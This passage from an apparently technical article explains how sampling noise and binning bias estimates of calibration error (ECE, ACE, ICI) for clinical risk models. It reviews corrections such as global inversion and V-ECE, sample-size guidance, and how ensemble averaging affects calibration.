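Other papers use similar labels for ECEs measured on much smaller validation sets. *Explainable and visualizable machine learning model development and validation* predicts five-year survival after prostate cancer surgery and describes ECEs below 0.08 as excellent. Its test set had about 119 patients, and its most accurate model classified 93% of them correctly. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model of that accuracy could have an average ECE as high as 0.06 from sampling error alone. An ECE just under 0.08 on so few patients could therefore come from a model with excellent calibration or from one whose predicted probabilities are off by several percentage points.

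*Machine learning–based prognostic prediction and subphenotype identification in trauma-induced coagulopathy* reports an ECE of 0.119 on 260 patients from another hospital and describes it as "some deviation". With ten bins and 260 patients, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of at most about 0.08, even in the worst case, where every risk is 50%. Some of the reported error is therefore probably real miscalibration.

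*Deep Learning for the Detection of Corneal Perforation* uses five bins instead of ten to reduce noise, because each of its test sets had only 30 patients, four or five of them with a perforation. This helps, but not enough. If every patient had a risk of 15%, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an average error of 0.11 with five bins of six patients, compared with 0.18 with ten bins of three.

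A paper may also label models by their calibration without stating a rule. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* (Ganeshan and Magesh, 2026) calls models with ECEs of 0.022 to 0.031 "well calibrated" and one with 0.051 moderately calibrated. Its table gives neither the number of patients nor the number of bins. If the test sets had a few hundred patients, a difference of 0.02 between two models could easily be noise.

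### Fewer bins hide miscalibration, more bins add noise

With unlimited data the noise disappears, and the only remaining error comes from cancellation within bins. The absolute value of an average gap is never larger than the average of the absolute gaps, so cancellation can make the binned estimate too low but never too high. Roelofs and colleagues cite a proof of this by Kumar, Liang and Ma. With a finite sample, the estimate can be too low or too high, depending on whether cancellation or noise is larger.

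For example, an overconfident model for a rare event might predict risks spread evenly between 0 and 10%, while the actual event rate rises linearly from 2.5% at the lowest prediction to 7.5% at the highest. The average prediction and the overall event rate are both 5%, and the true calibration error is 0.0125. The table shows the average estimate of this error for different numbers of equal-count bins.

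| Bins | 1,000 patients | 10,000 patients | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.0125 |

With one bin, the overestimates and underestimates cancel completely, and the small error that remains is noise. Two bins happen to be ideal here because the boundary between them lies exactly where the model changes from underestimating to overestimating risk. Ten bins add so much noise with 1,000 patients that the estimate is 1.7 times the true value, though they distort it only slightly with 10,000.

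The first row is also the ECE with ten equal-width bins, because every patient falls in the bin from 0 to 0.1. On 1,000 patients, the ECE therefore averages 0.005, less than half the true error, while the ACE with ten bins averages 0.021. The ECE has less noise, but it can't detect this kind of miscalibration, since a perfectly calibrated model with the same predicted risks would have the same average ECE. The ACE responds only slightly, since the perfectly calibrated model would have an average ACE of about 0.017.

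For rare events, the ECE is often lower than the ACE for the same model, because most patients fall in one or two of the ECE's equal-width bins. On a small validation set, the ACE can be high even when the model is well calibrated.

No single number of bins is best for every study. In their simulations, Roelofs and colleagues found that the number with the least bias grew with the sample size and also depended on the distribution of predictions and the true calibration curve. For a perfectly calibrated model, the least biased number was four or fewer at the sample sizes they tried. Choosing the bins well therefore requires some knowledge of the true curve, but an analyst who knew its shape would hardly need to estimate the calibration error.

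### Simulations with a known true error

Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias by simulating data for which they knew the true calibration error. They started with the outputs of ten image networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each network, they fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of its top probabilities and another to the share of correct answers at each probability, then calculated the true error from the two curves. They also drew 1,000 artificial data sets of each size from the curves, estimated the calibration error on each, and compared the average estimate with the true value.

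One simulation used a network made perfectly calibrated but with its realistic, very confident predictions unchanged. Across a million samples of 200 cases each, with 15 equal-width bins, the estimated calibration errors were systematically well above zero. Larger samples reduced this bias but did not remove it. With 5,000 cases, the estimate for a perfectly calibrated model could still be off by two percentage points.

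The bias also makes a single estimate hard to interpret. With 200 cases and equal-width bins, an estimated error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on the distribution of predictions. An analyst therefore can't correct the estimate by subtracting a fixed amount.

Equal-count bins consistently had less bias than equal-width bins in these simulations. Most cases fell in the top equal-width bin, and the few cases in the lower bins gave noisy averages. The advantage was smaller for ImageNet, where the predictions were less concentrated near 1.

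This ranking may not hold for ECE and ACE as clinical papers usually compute them, with absolute gaps. Roelofs and colleagues used squared gaps and left absolute gaps to future work. For a perfectly calibrated model, each occupied bin adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected average of the squared gaps, however few patients it holds, so sparse equal-width bins add as much noise as full ones. With absolute gaps, a bin's contribution is proportional to the square root of its share of the patients, so sparse bins add less noise than full ones. For the rare events above, equal-width bins had much less noise than equal-count bins.

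Roelofs and colleagues also tested whether the bias leads to wrong decisions. For each of the ten networks, they compared histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression to find which recalibration method gave the lowest error. Using the usual estimate with 15 equal-width bins, they picked the right method for three networks. Using an estimate with equal-count bins, whose number adapts to the data, they picked it for seven. This suggests that the bias can affect decisions, but the evidence is weak because the two estimates differed in success on only four networks. The "right" method was itself estimated from fitted curves. The comparison also changed both the type and the number of bins, so equal-count bins alone may not explain the improvement.

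Their last test measured how large a validation set must be to show that a model is miscalibrated. They spread the predictions evenly from 0 to 1 and allowed a false alarm for 5% of perfectly calibrated models. Detecting a true error of two percentage points required more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, neither estimate reliably detected an error of ten percentage points or less. These numbers would differ for a rare event, but few clinical validation sets have 10,000 patients.

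### One heart-attack model at four sample sizes

Simulated predictions may not resemble those of a clinical model, so Sadatsafavi and colleagues also used data from GUSTO-I, a trial of treatments for heart attack. Of its 40,830 patients, 2,851 (7.0%) died within 30 days. The researchers set aside 32,000 patients for validation and fitted two logistic regressions with the same seven predictors, one on all the remaining 8,830 patients and the other on a random 500 of them. They computed the ICI on validation sets of four sizes and repeated the procedure 100 times.

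| Patients in validation set | Average ICI, model fitted to 8,830 patients | Average ICI, model fitted to 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0130 | 0.0194 |
| 2,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0170 |
| 8,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0164 |
| 32,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0159 |

The models and the population are the same within each column, so only the bias can explain a systematic change with the size of the validation set. The ICI of the model fitted to 8,830 patients falls by two thirds as the validation set grows. With 500 validation patients, it is barely above the noise floor of 0.0120, so an analyst with only those patients would have no good evidence that the model was miscalibrated.

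The model fitted to 500 patients is worse, and its ICI changes much less with the size of the validation set. The bias therefore makes the difference between the two models look smaller. The worse model's ICI is 3.6 times the better one's when both are validated on 32,000 patients, but only 1.5 times when both are validated on 500.

Binning would have made the problem worse. With 500 patients and a death rate of 7%, the floor for ten equal-count bins could be as high as 0.029, more than twice the floor for the smooth curve. A smooth curve uses the outcomes of patients with nearby predictions, so it varies less by chance than ten separate event rates. Smoothing methods can still be biased near the lowest and highest predicted risks.

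### Comparing subgroups of different sizes

Researchers often compare calibration between patient groups, such as men and women or different ethnic groups, to check whether a model is fair. If they compare the raw ECE, ACE or ICI, the smaller group tends to look worse even if the model is equally well calibrated in both. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 patients from one group and 500 from another, all with risks near 10%. With ten equal-count bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ACE of 0.011 in the larger group and 0.033 in the smaller one.

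Sadatsafavi and colleagues cite a comparison in which the largest racial or ethnic group had more than ten times as many patients as the smallest. A tenfold difference in size makes the noise floor about three times as high in the smaller group.

Even groups of the same size can have different floors. The noise depends on p(1 − p), so if risks vary little within each group, a group with a 20% event rate has a floor about 1.8 times that of a group with a 5% rate.

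A model may really be worse for small groups, because groups with few patients in the validation data often had few in the development data as well. Researchers can't tell from the raw errors alone whether a small group's high error reflects this or noise. They can compare each group's error with its own noise floor, or use a bias correction.

### How large a validation set should be

In an older rule of thumb from 2016, Van Calster and colleagues recommended at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it to estimate the calibration intercept and slope, and at least 200 of each for a flexible calibration curve. With an event rate of 10%, the minimum for a curve requires 2,000 patients in total. They based this minimum partly on simulations in which a correct model's calibration curves varied widely on small validation sets, more than its calibration slope did.

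*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) argues that such rules are only a starting point, because precision also depends on how the predicted risks are distributed. It recommends calculating the sample size for each model and setting. The researcher specifies the expected event rate, the distribution of predicted risks and the model's expected performance, and chooses how narrow the confidence intervals should be. The researcher then calculates the sample size needed for each of the observed-to-expected ratio, the calibration slope, the AUROC and the net benefit, and uses the largest as the minimum sample size.

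The example model predicts deterioration in adults admitted to hospital with covid-19, with an event rate of 43%. The calculation gave 949 patients, 408 with the event, for estimating the calibration slope with a 95% confidence interval 0.3 wide. Estimating the observed-to-expected ratio requires 423 patients, and the AUROC 347.

The slope only summarizes the calibration curve, so Riley and colleagues also suggest simulating many validation sets of the planned size from a perfectly calibrated model and plotting all the curves together. With 100 patients per set, the curves varied so much that they were almost useless. At predicted risks below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30%, and at a predicted risk of 90%, from about 60% to 100%. The table gives the typical spread for larger sets.

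| Patients | Basis for the size | Typical spread of the curves, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 events | 20 to 25 |
| 466 | 200 events | 15 to 20 |
| 949 | Slope interval 0.3 wide | 5 to 15 |
| 2,137 | Slope interval 0.2 wide | 5 to 10 |

Riley and colleagues consider 949 patients a sensible target, because more than doubling that number would make the curves only slightly more precise. They add that the curves should at least be precise around the risk thresholds doctors use for decisions. The study would need more patients if the predicted risks were less spread out than expected.

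None of these calculations sets a target for the ECE or ACE. In a sample of 949 patients with the distribution of risks in the covid-19 example, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an average ACE of about 0.035 with ten bins. A validation set can therefore be large enough to estimate the calibration slope well but too small to distinguish an average gap of one percentage point from a gap of three using an uncorrected ACE.

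## Corrected estimates and measures without bins

Statisticians have proposed reducing the bias in estimates of calibration error by subtracting an estimate of the noise, replacing the bins with a smooth curve, or avoiding absolute values. Each method depends on an assumption that can fail in clinical data.

### Subtracting the noise from squared gaps

Noise is easiest to remove from squared gaps. If the estimated gap in a bin has a true value e and a standard error σ, its square averages e² + σ², so an analyst can estimate σ² and subtract it:

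corrected squared error = sum over bins of (n / N) × [(o − p)² − o(1 − o)/(n − 1)].

The symbols are the same as in the ECE formula. Roelofs and colleagues credit this debiased estimator to two 2012 papers from weather and climate forecasting, one by Bröcker and the other by Ferro and Fricker.

Suppose a bin holds 20 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, and four of them have the event. The squared gap is 0.01, and subtracting the estimated noise of 0.2 × 0.8/19 = 0.0084 leaves 0.0016. With two events, the gap is zero and the result is −0.0047. If every patient's true risk is 10%, the results average exactly zero over many samples.

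The correction works on average but can be poor in a single sample. If 20 patients in a bin each have a predicted and true risk of 10%, there is a 12% chance that none of them has an event. The estimated noise is then zero, so the correction subtracts nothing from the squared gap of 0.01. The formula also assumes that patients in the same bin have similar risks, and it subtracts slightly too much if they don't. It can't detect miscalibration that cancels out within a bin.

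The corrected estimate is a squared error, which is hard to compare with an ECE or ACE. Taking the square root gives a figure in percentage points, but analysts must first replace negative estimates with zero. This raises the average estimate, so some upward bias returns.

### Letting the data choose the number of bins

Roelofs and colleagues proposed the sweep estimator, which chooses the number of bins from the data. The analyst starts with two equal-count bins and adds one at a time as long as the event rate never falls from one bin to the next. The analyst then calculates the calibration error using the last number of bins that met this condition.

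For example, 1,200 patients might have event rates of 4% and 15% in two bins, and 3%, 6% and 19.5% in three. With four bins, the rates are 3%, 5%, 4.7% and 25.3%. The third rate is lower than the second, so the analyst uses three bins. Those two rates differ by a single event, 15 against 14, so where the sweep stops can easily depend on chance.

The method assumes that the true event rate never falls as the predicted risk rises. Roelofs and colleagues argue that this should hold for a model fitted by maximum likelihood to unlimited data, if the validation patients come from the same population. It may not hold at another hospital if doctors there treat the patients at highest risk more intensively, because those patients could then have fewer events than patients at moderate risk. The sweep would tend to stop before the bins were narrow enough to show the drop.

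In simulations based on image networks, the sweep estimator had an average absolute bias of 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for the debiased estimator with 15 equal-count bins. But for perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator was less biased. The sweep estimator limits the number of noisy bins but doesn't subtract the noise that remains. The better choice therefore depends on how miscalibrated the model is, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. Both comparisons used squared gaps, so the results may not apply to the usual ECE and ACE.

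### Measures from a smoothed curve

In *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics*, Austin and Steyerberg (2019) introduced the ICI, the average distance across patients between a smooth calibration curve and the diagonal. They also proposed E50, the median of these distances, and E90, their 90th percentile. Emax, an older measure by Harrell, is the largest distance anywhere on the curve.

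Austin and Steyerberg compared these measures on four models of 30-day mortality after a heart attack. They fitted the models to 9,298 patients admitted between 1999 and 2001 and validated them on 6,932 patients admitted in 2004 and 2005.

| Model | ICI | E50 | E90 | Emax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, linear effects | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.238 |
| Logistic regression, curved effects | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.227 |
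| Random forest | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| Boosted trees | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.182 |

The random forest is the worst model by the first three measures and the best by Emax. The logistic regressions' largest gaps affect few patients. Even among patients with a predicted risk above 10%, the linear model had an E90 of only 0.060. Emax also depends heavily on how the analyst draws the curve. A different implementation of local regression lowered the linear model's Emax from 0.238 to 0.158, but its ICI only from 0.014 to 0.013.

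Smoothing alone doesn't remove the upward bias, because the curve still departs from the diagonal by chance. In simulations, Austin and Steyerberg found that all four measures fell towards zero for correctly specified models as the development and validation sets grew together. The fall therefore reflects both better models and less noise.

### Four corrections for a smoothed curve

Sadatsafavi and colleagues proposed four corrections for the ICI. Each needs only the estimated gap between the curve and the diagonal at each patient's predicted risk, and the standard error of that gap. Standard software for smooth curves provides both. The corrections assume that the estimated gap is approximately normally distributed around the true gap.

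The two plug-in methods treat the estimated gap as the true gap. The formula for the average absolute gap in the previous section then gives the expected bias at each patient's predicted risk, and the analyst subtracts this bias from the absolute estimated gap. The result is negative if the estimated gap is smaller than about 0.44 standard errors. The local plug-in method sets each negative value to zero before averaging. The global plug-in method averages first, then sets the average to zero if it is negative.

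Plug-in methods usually subtract too little bias when the model is well calibrated. The bias is largest where the true gap is zero, but these methods calculate the bias from the estimated gap, which is rarely zero, so they underestimate it.

The inversion methods instead look for the true gap that would produce the estimated one on average. In local inversion, the analyst solves this separately at each patient's predicted risk. If the estimated gap is below 0.80 standard errors, which is the average from noise alone, the corrected gap is zero. Global inversion shrinks the whole error curve by a single factor k between 0 and 1, chosen so that

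sum over patients of m(k × |ê|, σ) = sum over patients of |ê|.

Here ê is a patient's estimated gap, σ is its standard error, and m(e, σ) is the average absolute estimated gap that would result from a true gap of e. The corrected ICI is k times the original, and k is zero if the original ICI is no higher than the noise floor. The method assumes the true error curve has the same shape as the estimated one but is smaller.

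Suppose the estimated gaps for four patients are 1, 2, 3 and 6 percentage points, each with a standard error of 3 points.

| Estimated gap | Local plug-in | Global plug-in | Local inversion | Global inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0 | −0.005 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.013 |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.038 |
| Average: 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.019 |

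The first three methods hardly change the largest gap, because it is two standard errors from zero. Global inversion multiplies every gap by 0.63, which reduces the largest one to 0.038. The reduction helps if that gap is mostly noise, but it removes real miscalibration from the estimate if the model is wrong only in that part of the risk range.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues also give a short R function for global inversion and apply it to a data set of 248 people. The original ICI is 0.055 and the noise floor is 0.043. The function finds k = 0.68, which gives a corrected ICI of 0.038.

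The same equation can be applied to bins. In hospital A from the earlier example, the ACE with five bins was 0.022. The noise floor estimated from the event rates is 0.015, and global inversion would lower the ACE to about 0.019. But Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested their methods only on smooth curves, and their function does not accept a standard error of zero, which a bin without events would have.

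### How well the four corrections work

Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested the corrections on simulated patients whose true risks they knew. Some models gave every patient the true risk. The others were logistic regressions fitted to 1,000 patients, most of which omitted a curved effect or an interaction. The validation sets had between 250 and 4,000 patients, and the researchers repeated each scenario 1,000 times. The table gives the results for curves fitted by local regression (LOESS).

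| | No correction | Local plug-in | Global plug-in | Local inversion | Global inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ICI when the true value is zero | 0.0245 | 0.0180 | 0.0139 | 0.0149 | 0.0083 |
| Average size of the bias, miscalibrated models | 0.0087 | 0.0044 | 0.0026 | 0.0030 | 0.0024 |
| Average absolute error, miscalibrated models | 0.0127 | 0.0112 | 0.0112 | 0.0110 | 0.0124 |

Global inversion removed two thirds of the bias for perfectly calibrated models, more than any other method. The remaining bias of 0.0083 arises because the corrected ICI cannot be negative.

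The last row shows how far a single estimate typically was from the truth. For miscalibrated models, global inversion reduced the bias by 72% but this typical error by only 2%. When miscalibration was moderate, with a true ICI of around 0.04, global inversion subtracted too much and the typical error rose slightly. With curves from a generalised additive model, its typical error over all the miscalibrated models was 10% higher than with no correction (0.0120 against 0.0109).

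Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend global inversion despite this drawback, partly because it corrects E90 well. For perfectly calibrated models, the average E90 was 0.046 without correction, 0.041 to 0.043 with the other methods and 0.015 with global inversion. E90 depends on the largest gaps, which the other methods leave almost unchanged.

They also applied the corrections to the GUSTO-I heart-attack data, where the uncorrected ICI of the better model had fallen by two thirds as the validation set grew. The table gives the corrected ICI values for that model.

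| Patients in validation set | Local plug-in | Global plug-in | Local inversion | Global inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0100 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 | 0.0067 |
| 2,000 | 0.0057 | 0.0051 | 0.0050 | 0.0041 |
| 8,000 | 0.0042 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 | 0.0033 |
| 32,000 | 0.0041 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 0.0039 |

An ideal correction would give the same average in every row. Global inversion comes closest, but its average with 500 validation patients is 1.7 times its average with 32,000. The worse model, fitted to 500 patients, had corrected ICIs between 0.0144 and 0.0160 at all four validation sizes. With 500 validation patients, global inversion raised the ratio of the worse model's ICI to the better model's from 1.5 to 2.1. With 32,000, the ratio was about four, so the correction recovered only part of the difference between the models.

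All four methods depend on the quality of the smooth curve. If the curve is too flat to follow a real bend, or is biased at the lowest and highest risks, correcting for noise won't fix the problem.

### Using only the direction of the error

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid the bias from absolute values by using separate patients to decide the direction of the error and to measure its size. They divide the validation set into five parts and fit a recalibration model to four of them, which estimates the event rate at each predicted risk. For each patient in the fifth part, they then compute

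- outcome − predicted risk, if the recalibrated risk is higher than the original prediction
- predicted risk − outcome, if it is lower.

They repeat this with each part held out in turn and average over all patients. If the average is negative, they report zero.

Suppose that 1,000 held-out patients have a predicted risk of 8% and 120 of them have the event. If the recalibration model correctly puts their risk above 8%, the average is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04, the size of the gap. The average is the same whether the model puts their risk at 9% or 20%, because only the direction of the correction counts. If it puts their risk below 8%, the average is −0.04.

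For a perfectly calibrated model, outcomes minus predictions average zero, whichever direction the recalibration model gives. The estimator therefore has no upward bias until analysts set negative estimates to zero. But if they chose the direction using the same patients, it would always match the observed gap, so the estimator would again take the gap's absolute value and be biased upward.

The estimator tends to be too low instead. Each wrong direction subtracts from the total, so the estimator's average, before negative results are set to zero, can't exceed the true calibration error. Wrong directions are most likely where the model is almost calibrated, and there they lower the estimate only slightly.

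Berta and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator of calibration error exists. If a model predicts 50% for everyone in a population with an event rate of θ, its true calibration error is |θ − 0.5|. The probability of any particular set of outcomes is a polynomial in θ, and so is the average value of any estimator computed from them. But |θ − 0.5| has a sharp corner at 0.5, which no polynomial has, so an estimator's average value can't equal the true error at every event rate.

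To test their estimator, Berta and colleagues took predictions from 176 models for yes-or-no outcomes, eight for each of 22 data sets. For each model, they fitted a second, flexible model to the predictions and real outcomes, treated the fitted event rates as the truth, and drew new outcomes from them. This gave realistic data with a known calibration error. The median true error was 0.012, and the test sets had 947 to 9,632 cases.

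The standard version of V-ECE, which uses boosted trees for recalibration, was significantly more accurate than 11 of the 15 other estimators of the average absolute gap. A version with a simple three-parameter recalibration was slightly more accurate than the standard one. Most estimators that used the same cases for fitting and evaluation overestimated the gap in 69% to 98% of the simulated data sets, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE.

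But an ACE with 15 bins was statistically tied with the standard version of V-ECE. Estimators that reuse the same cases were also better at ranking the eight models within each data set by their average absolute gap. For yes-or-no outcomes, V-ECE's main advantage therefore seems to be that it rarely exaggerates miscalibration. Many of the models were well calibrated, so the results could differ for models with larger calibration errors.

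V-ECE can also divide the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, which Berta and colleagues define by the predicted class. If a patient's predicted risk is below 50%, the predicted class is "no event", so "overconfidence" means that the predicted risk is too low. For a rare event, their overconfidence component therefore measures how much the model underestimates risk.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that V-ECE doesn't provide E50 or E90, and that the result may depend on the number of parts. However, it may be less sensitive to a biased smooth curve than their corrections, because the curve only has to be on the correct side of the diagonal.

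### Cumulative differences

Some measures need neither bins nor a smooth curve. The analyst sorts patients by predicted risk and keeps a running total of outcomes minus predictions, divided by the number of patients. The total rises where the model underestimates risk and falls where it overestimates it. Roelofs and colleagues mention one such measure, by Gupta and colleagues. It is based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and takes the largest distance between the cumulative totals of outcomes and predictions.

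In hospital A, the 1% group has four more events than predicted and the 3% group has two more, so the total rises to six. It falls to zero over the 5% and 9% groups, stays there for the 14% group, and ends at ten after the 50% group. Dividing the largest total, ten, by 1,000 gives a measure of 0.010. In hospital B, the total stays at zero until the 14% group, rises to ten, and returns to zero after the 50% group. The measure is therefore 0.010 for both hospitals, whereas the ECE and ACE ranked them differently.

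The true gaps average about 0.02 in both hospitals. The cumulative measure is only half as large because underestimates and overestimates at different risks partly cancel in the running total. In an unlimited population, the measure cannot exceed the true calibration error, but it can be far below it if the model alternates many times between underestimating and overestimating across the range of risks.

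Chance still moves the running total away from zero, but less than it inflates the ACE. With 1,000 patients whose risks are all close to 10%, a perfectly calibrated model would have a cumulative measure of about 0.012 on average, compared with 0.024 for an ACE with ten bins. The analyst also doesn't have to choose a number of bins or a degree of smoothing, so two analysts with the same data should get the same result unless they order tied predictions differently.

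### Confidence intervals for calibration error

Austin and Steyerberg computed 95% confidence intervals for the ICI with 2,000 bootstrap samples. For each sample, they resampled both the development and the validation patients, refitted the model and recalculated the ICI. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recalculated values. For the logistic regression with curved effects, the ICI was 0.013 (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.023).

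An interval taken from bootstrap values of the integrated calibration index (ICI) can't contain zero, because each value is an average of absolute values and is therefore positive. The interval is also too high. For a perfectly calibrated model, resampling adds about as much variance as the validation set's own noise, so the average bootstrap ICI is about √2 (1.4) times the noise floor.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest applying global inversion or the global plug-in method to every bootstrap sample. Both methods can give an ICI of exactly zero. If at least 2.5% (50 of 2,000) of the corrected values are zero, the 95% interval starts at zero and the data are compatible with a perfectly calibrated model.

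They haven't tested how often these intervals contain the true ICI. The corrected interval may still be too high, because the correction removes only as much noise as one round of sampling adds, and a bootstrap sample also contains the chance gaps between predicted and observed risk in the original validation set.

Intervals for the difference between two models avoid the problem with zero, because a difference can be negative. In the heart-attack study, the ICI of the random forest was 0.014 higher than that of the logistic regression with curved effects (interval 0.006 to 0.020). The ICI of the boosted trees was 0.006 lower than that of the random forest, but the interval ran from −0.014 to 0.004, so that difference could be due to chance.

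### Why the STRATOS guidance prefers a plot

The paper by Van Calster and colleagues that uses the ADNEX ovarian tumour model comes from STRATOS, an international initiative that writes guidance on statistical methods. The final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. It reviews 32 performance measures and recommends that every validation study include the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event.

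The ECE and ICI are neither on this list nor among the 15 measures that Van Calster and colleagues warn against. They object that the ECE depends on how the analyst groups patients and the ICI on how the analyst smooths the curve. Neither measure shows the direction of the error, which can differ between parts of the risk range. Van Calster and colleagues therefore call a calibration plot with confidence intervals the key tool for assessing calibration.

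They advise against replacing the plot with a statistical test such as Hosmer–Lemeshow, which checks whether the grouped event rates differ from the predictions by more than chance would explain. Such a test can miss serious miscalibration in a small study and give a significant result for a trivial error in a very large one. In the heart-attack study, the test rejected all four models with p-values below 0.005, including the two with ICIs of only 0.013 and 0.014.

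Confidence intervals on the plot show where the data are too sparse to judge the model. The validation set for ADNEX had 894 women, so each of ten equal groups has about 89. If half the women in a group have a malignant tumour, the 95% interval for that group's event rate runs from about 40% to 60%. An interval on the plot can include perfect calibration (the diagonal), unlike an ordinary interval for the ICI.

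The observed-to-expected ratio for ADNEX was 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.29), which means that its average predicted risk was about 39%, while 49% of the women had a malignant tumour. The ECE must therefore be at least 0.09, however the predictions are binned. But a model that overestimated every risk by nine percentage points would also have an ECE of 0.09. Only the plot, where the ADNEX curve lies above the diagonal, distinguishes the two models.

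The calibration slope was close to 1 (0.93, interval 0.83 to 1.05), so raising every prediction would correct most of the error. Adding the calibration intercept of 0.81 to the logit of each prediction would raise a predicted risk from 10% to 20%. Van Calster and colleagues adjusted both the intercept and the slope, which moved the curve closer to the diagonal and left the ranking of the women unchanged.

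## How averaging over models changes predicted risks

If researchers retrain a neural network on the same data and settings but with a different random seed, it can give the same patient a different risk. Many researchers therefore train several models and average their predictions. The Brier score of the averaged prediction is never worse than the average of the individual models' Brier scores. Its calibration can be better or worse than theirs, depending on why the models disagree.

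### The marginalised prediction

Let p(x, w) be the risk that a model with parameters w gives to a patient with predictors x. A Bayesian method doesn't settle on one value of w. It assigns a posterior distribution π(w | data), which describes how plausible each value is given the development data, and averages the predicted risk over that distribution:

p̄(x) = ∫ p(x, w) π(w | data) dw.

This is called marginalising over models. A neural network has too many parameters for anyone to compute the integral exactly, so analysts approximate it with an average of M predictions:

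p̄(x) ≈ (1/M) × [p₁(x) + … + p_M(x)].

In *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020) predicted deaths in intensive care and obtained the M models in two ways. For an ensemble, they searched for the best settings and trained M copies of the network that differed only in the random seed. For the Bayesian version, they trained one network whose parameters have normal distributions, with learned means and variances, instead of fixed values. Training brings these distributions as close as possible to the true posterior, an approach called variational inference. They then drew M samples from the learned distributions.

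A third way is dropout, which switches off a random part of the network for each prediction, so M runs for the same patient give M different risks.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) describes an ensemble of separately trained networks as a crude but practical approximation of the integral. Each training run finds one plausible setting of the parameters, and the average weights these settings equally.

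The results below apply to averages of probabilities. Averaging on the logit scale gives different predicted risks. If one model predicts 1% and another 50%, the average probability is 25.5%, but averaging the logits and converting back gives 9%.

### What averaging guarantees for proper scores

For a patient with outcome y (1 for an event, 0 otherwise), the squared error of the average prediction is

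(p̄ − y)² = average of (p_m − y)² − average of (p_m − p̄)².

*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) calls the last term the ambiguity. It measures how much the models disagree and is never negative, so the averaged prediction's Brier score is never worse than the mean of the models' Brier scores. Suppose two models predict 5% and 15% for a patient who has the event. Their squared errors are 0.9025 and 0.7225, with a mean of 0.8125. The average prediction of 10% has a squared error of 0.81, which is lower than that mean by the ambiguity, 0.0025.

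The same guarantee holds for the log-likelihood. The penalty for a patient who has the event is −ln(p), which is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average prediction's penalty is at most the mean of the individual models' penalties. In the example, the two models' penalties are 3.00 and 1.90, with a mean of 2.45, while the average prediction's penalty is 2.30.

Both guarantees hold for each patient separately, so they hold on every validation set, however bad the models are. But they compare the average with a typical model, not the best one. If the true risk is 10% and the models predict 10% and 50%, their average of 30% is much worse than the first model alone.

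The guarantee covers only the sum of the Brier score's calibration and refinement terms, so it does not apply to calibration error. Averaging also changes which patients share a predicted risk, and therefore the event rate among patients with the same prediction. An averaged model can separate high-risk from low-risk patients better than the models it combines and still be less well calibrated.

### Two cases with opposite results

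In case A, every patient has a true risk of 10%, but each model predicts 5% or 15% at random, independently of the other models. The event rate is 10% both among patients with a prediction of 5% and among those with a prediction of 15%, so the true calibration error of one model is 0.05. Averaging two models gives half the patients the correct 10%, a quarter 5% and a quarter 15%, which halves the error to 0.025. With ten models the error is 0.012, and with 100 it is 0.004.

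In case B, the true risk depends on two characteristics, a and b, which are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1:

true risk = 0.10 + 0.04a + 0.04b.

One model sees only a and predicts 0.10 + 0.04a. The other sees only b and predicts 0.10 + 0.04b. Both are perfectly calibrated. Among patients to whom the first model gives a risk of 14%, for example, half have a true risk of 18% and half have 10%, so their event rate is 14%. The average of the two models is not calibrated:

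| a, b | Share of patients | Average prediction | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both −1 | 25% | 6% | 2% |
| One of each | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Both +1 | 25% | 14% | 18% |

The error is four percentage points for half the patients and zero for the rest, so the true calibration error is 0.02. When a and b are both +1, each model correctly raises the predicted risk, and the two increases should be added. Averaging halves their sum, which makes the averaged prediction underconfident.

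The next table compares the two cases. The excess Brier score is a model's expected Brier score minus that of a model that predicts every patient's true risk.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, one model | 0.050 | 0 |
| Calibration error, average of two | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| Excess Brier score, one model | 0.0025 | 0.0016 |
| Excess Brier score, average of two | 0.00125 | 0.0008 |

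Averaging halves the excess Brier score in both cases. It moves predictions towards the middle. This helps in case A, where the differences between models are noise, but harms calibration in case B, where the differences carry information about the patient.

Networks that differ only in their random seed use the same data and predictors, so much of their disagreement may be noise. Case B is closer to an ensemble in which one model uses laboratory results and another uses clinical notes.

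Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. If each model in case A predicted 8% or 18% instead, the average of many models would approach 13%, and a calibration error of 0.03 would remain.

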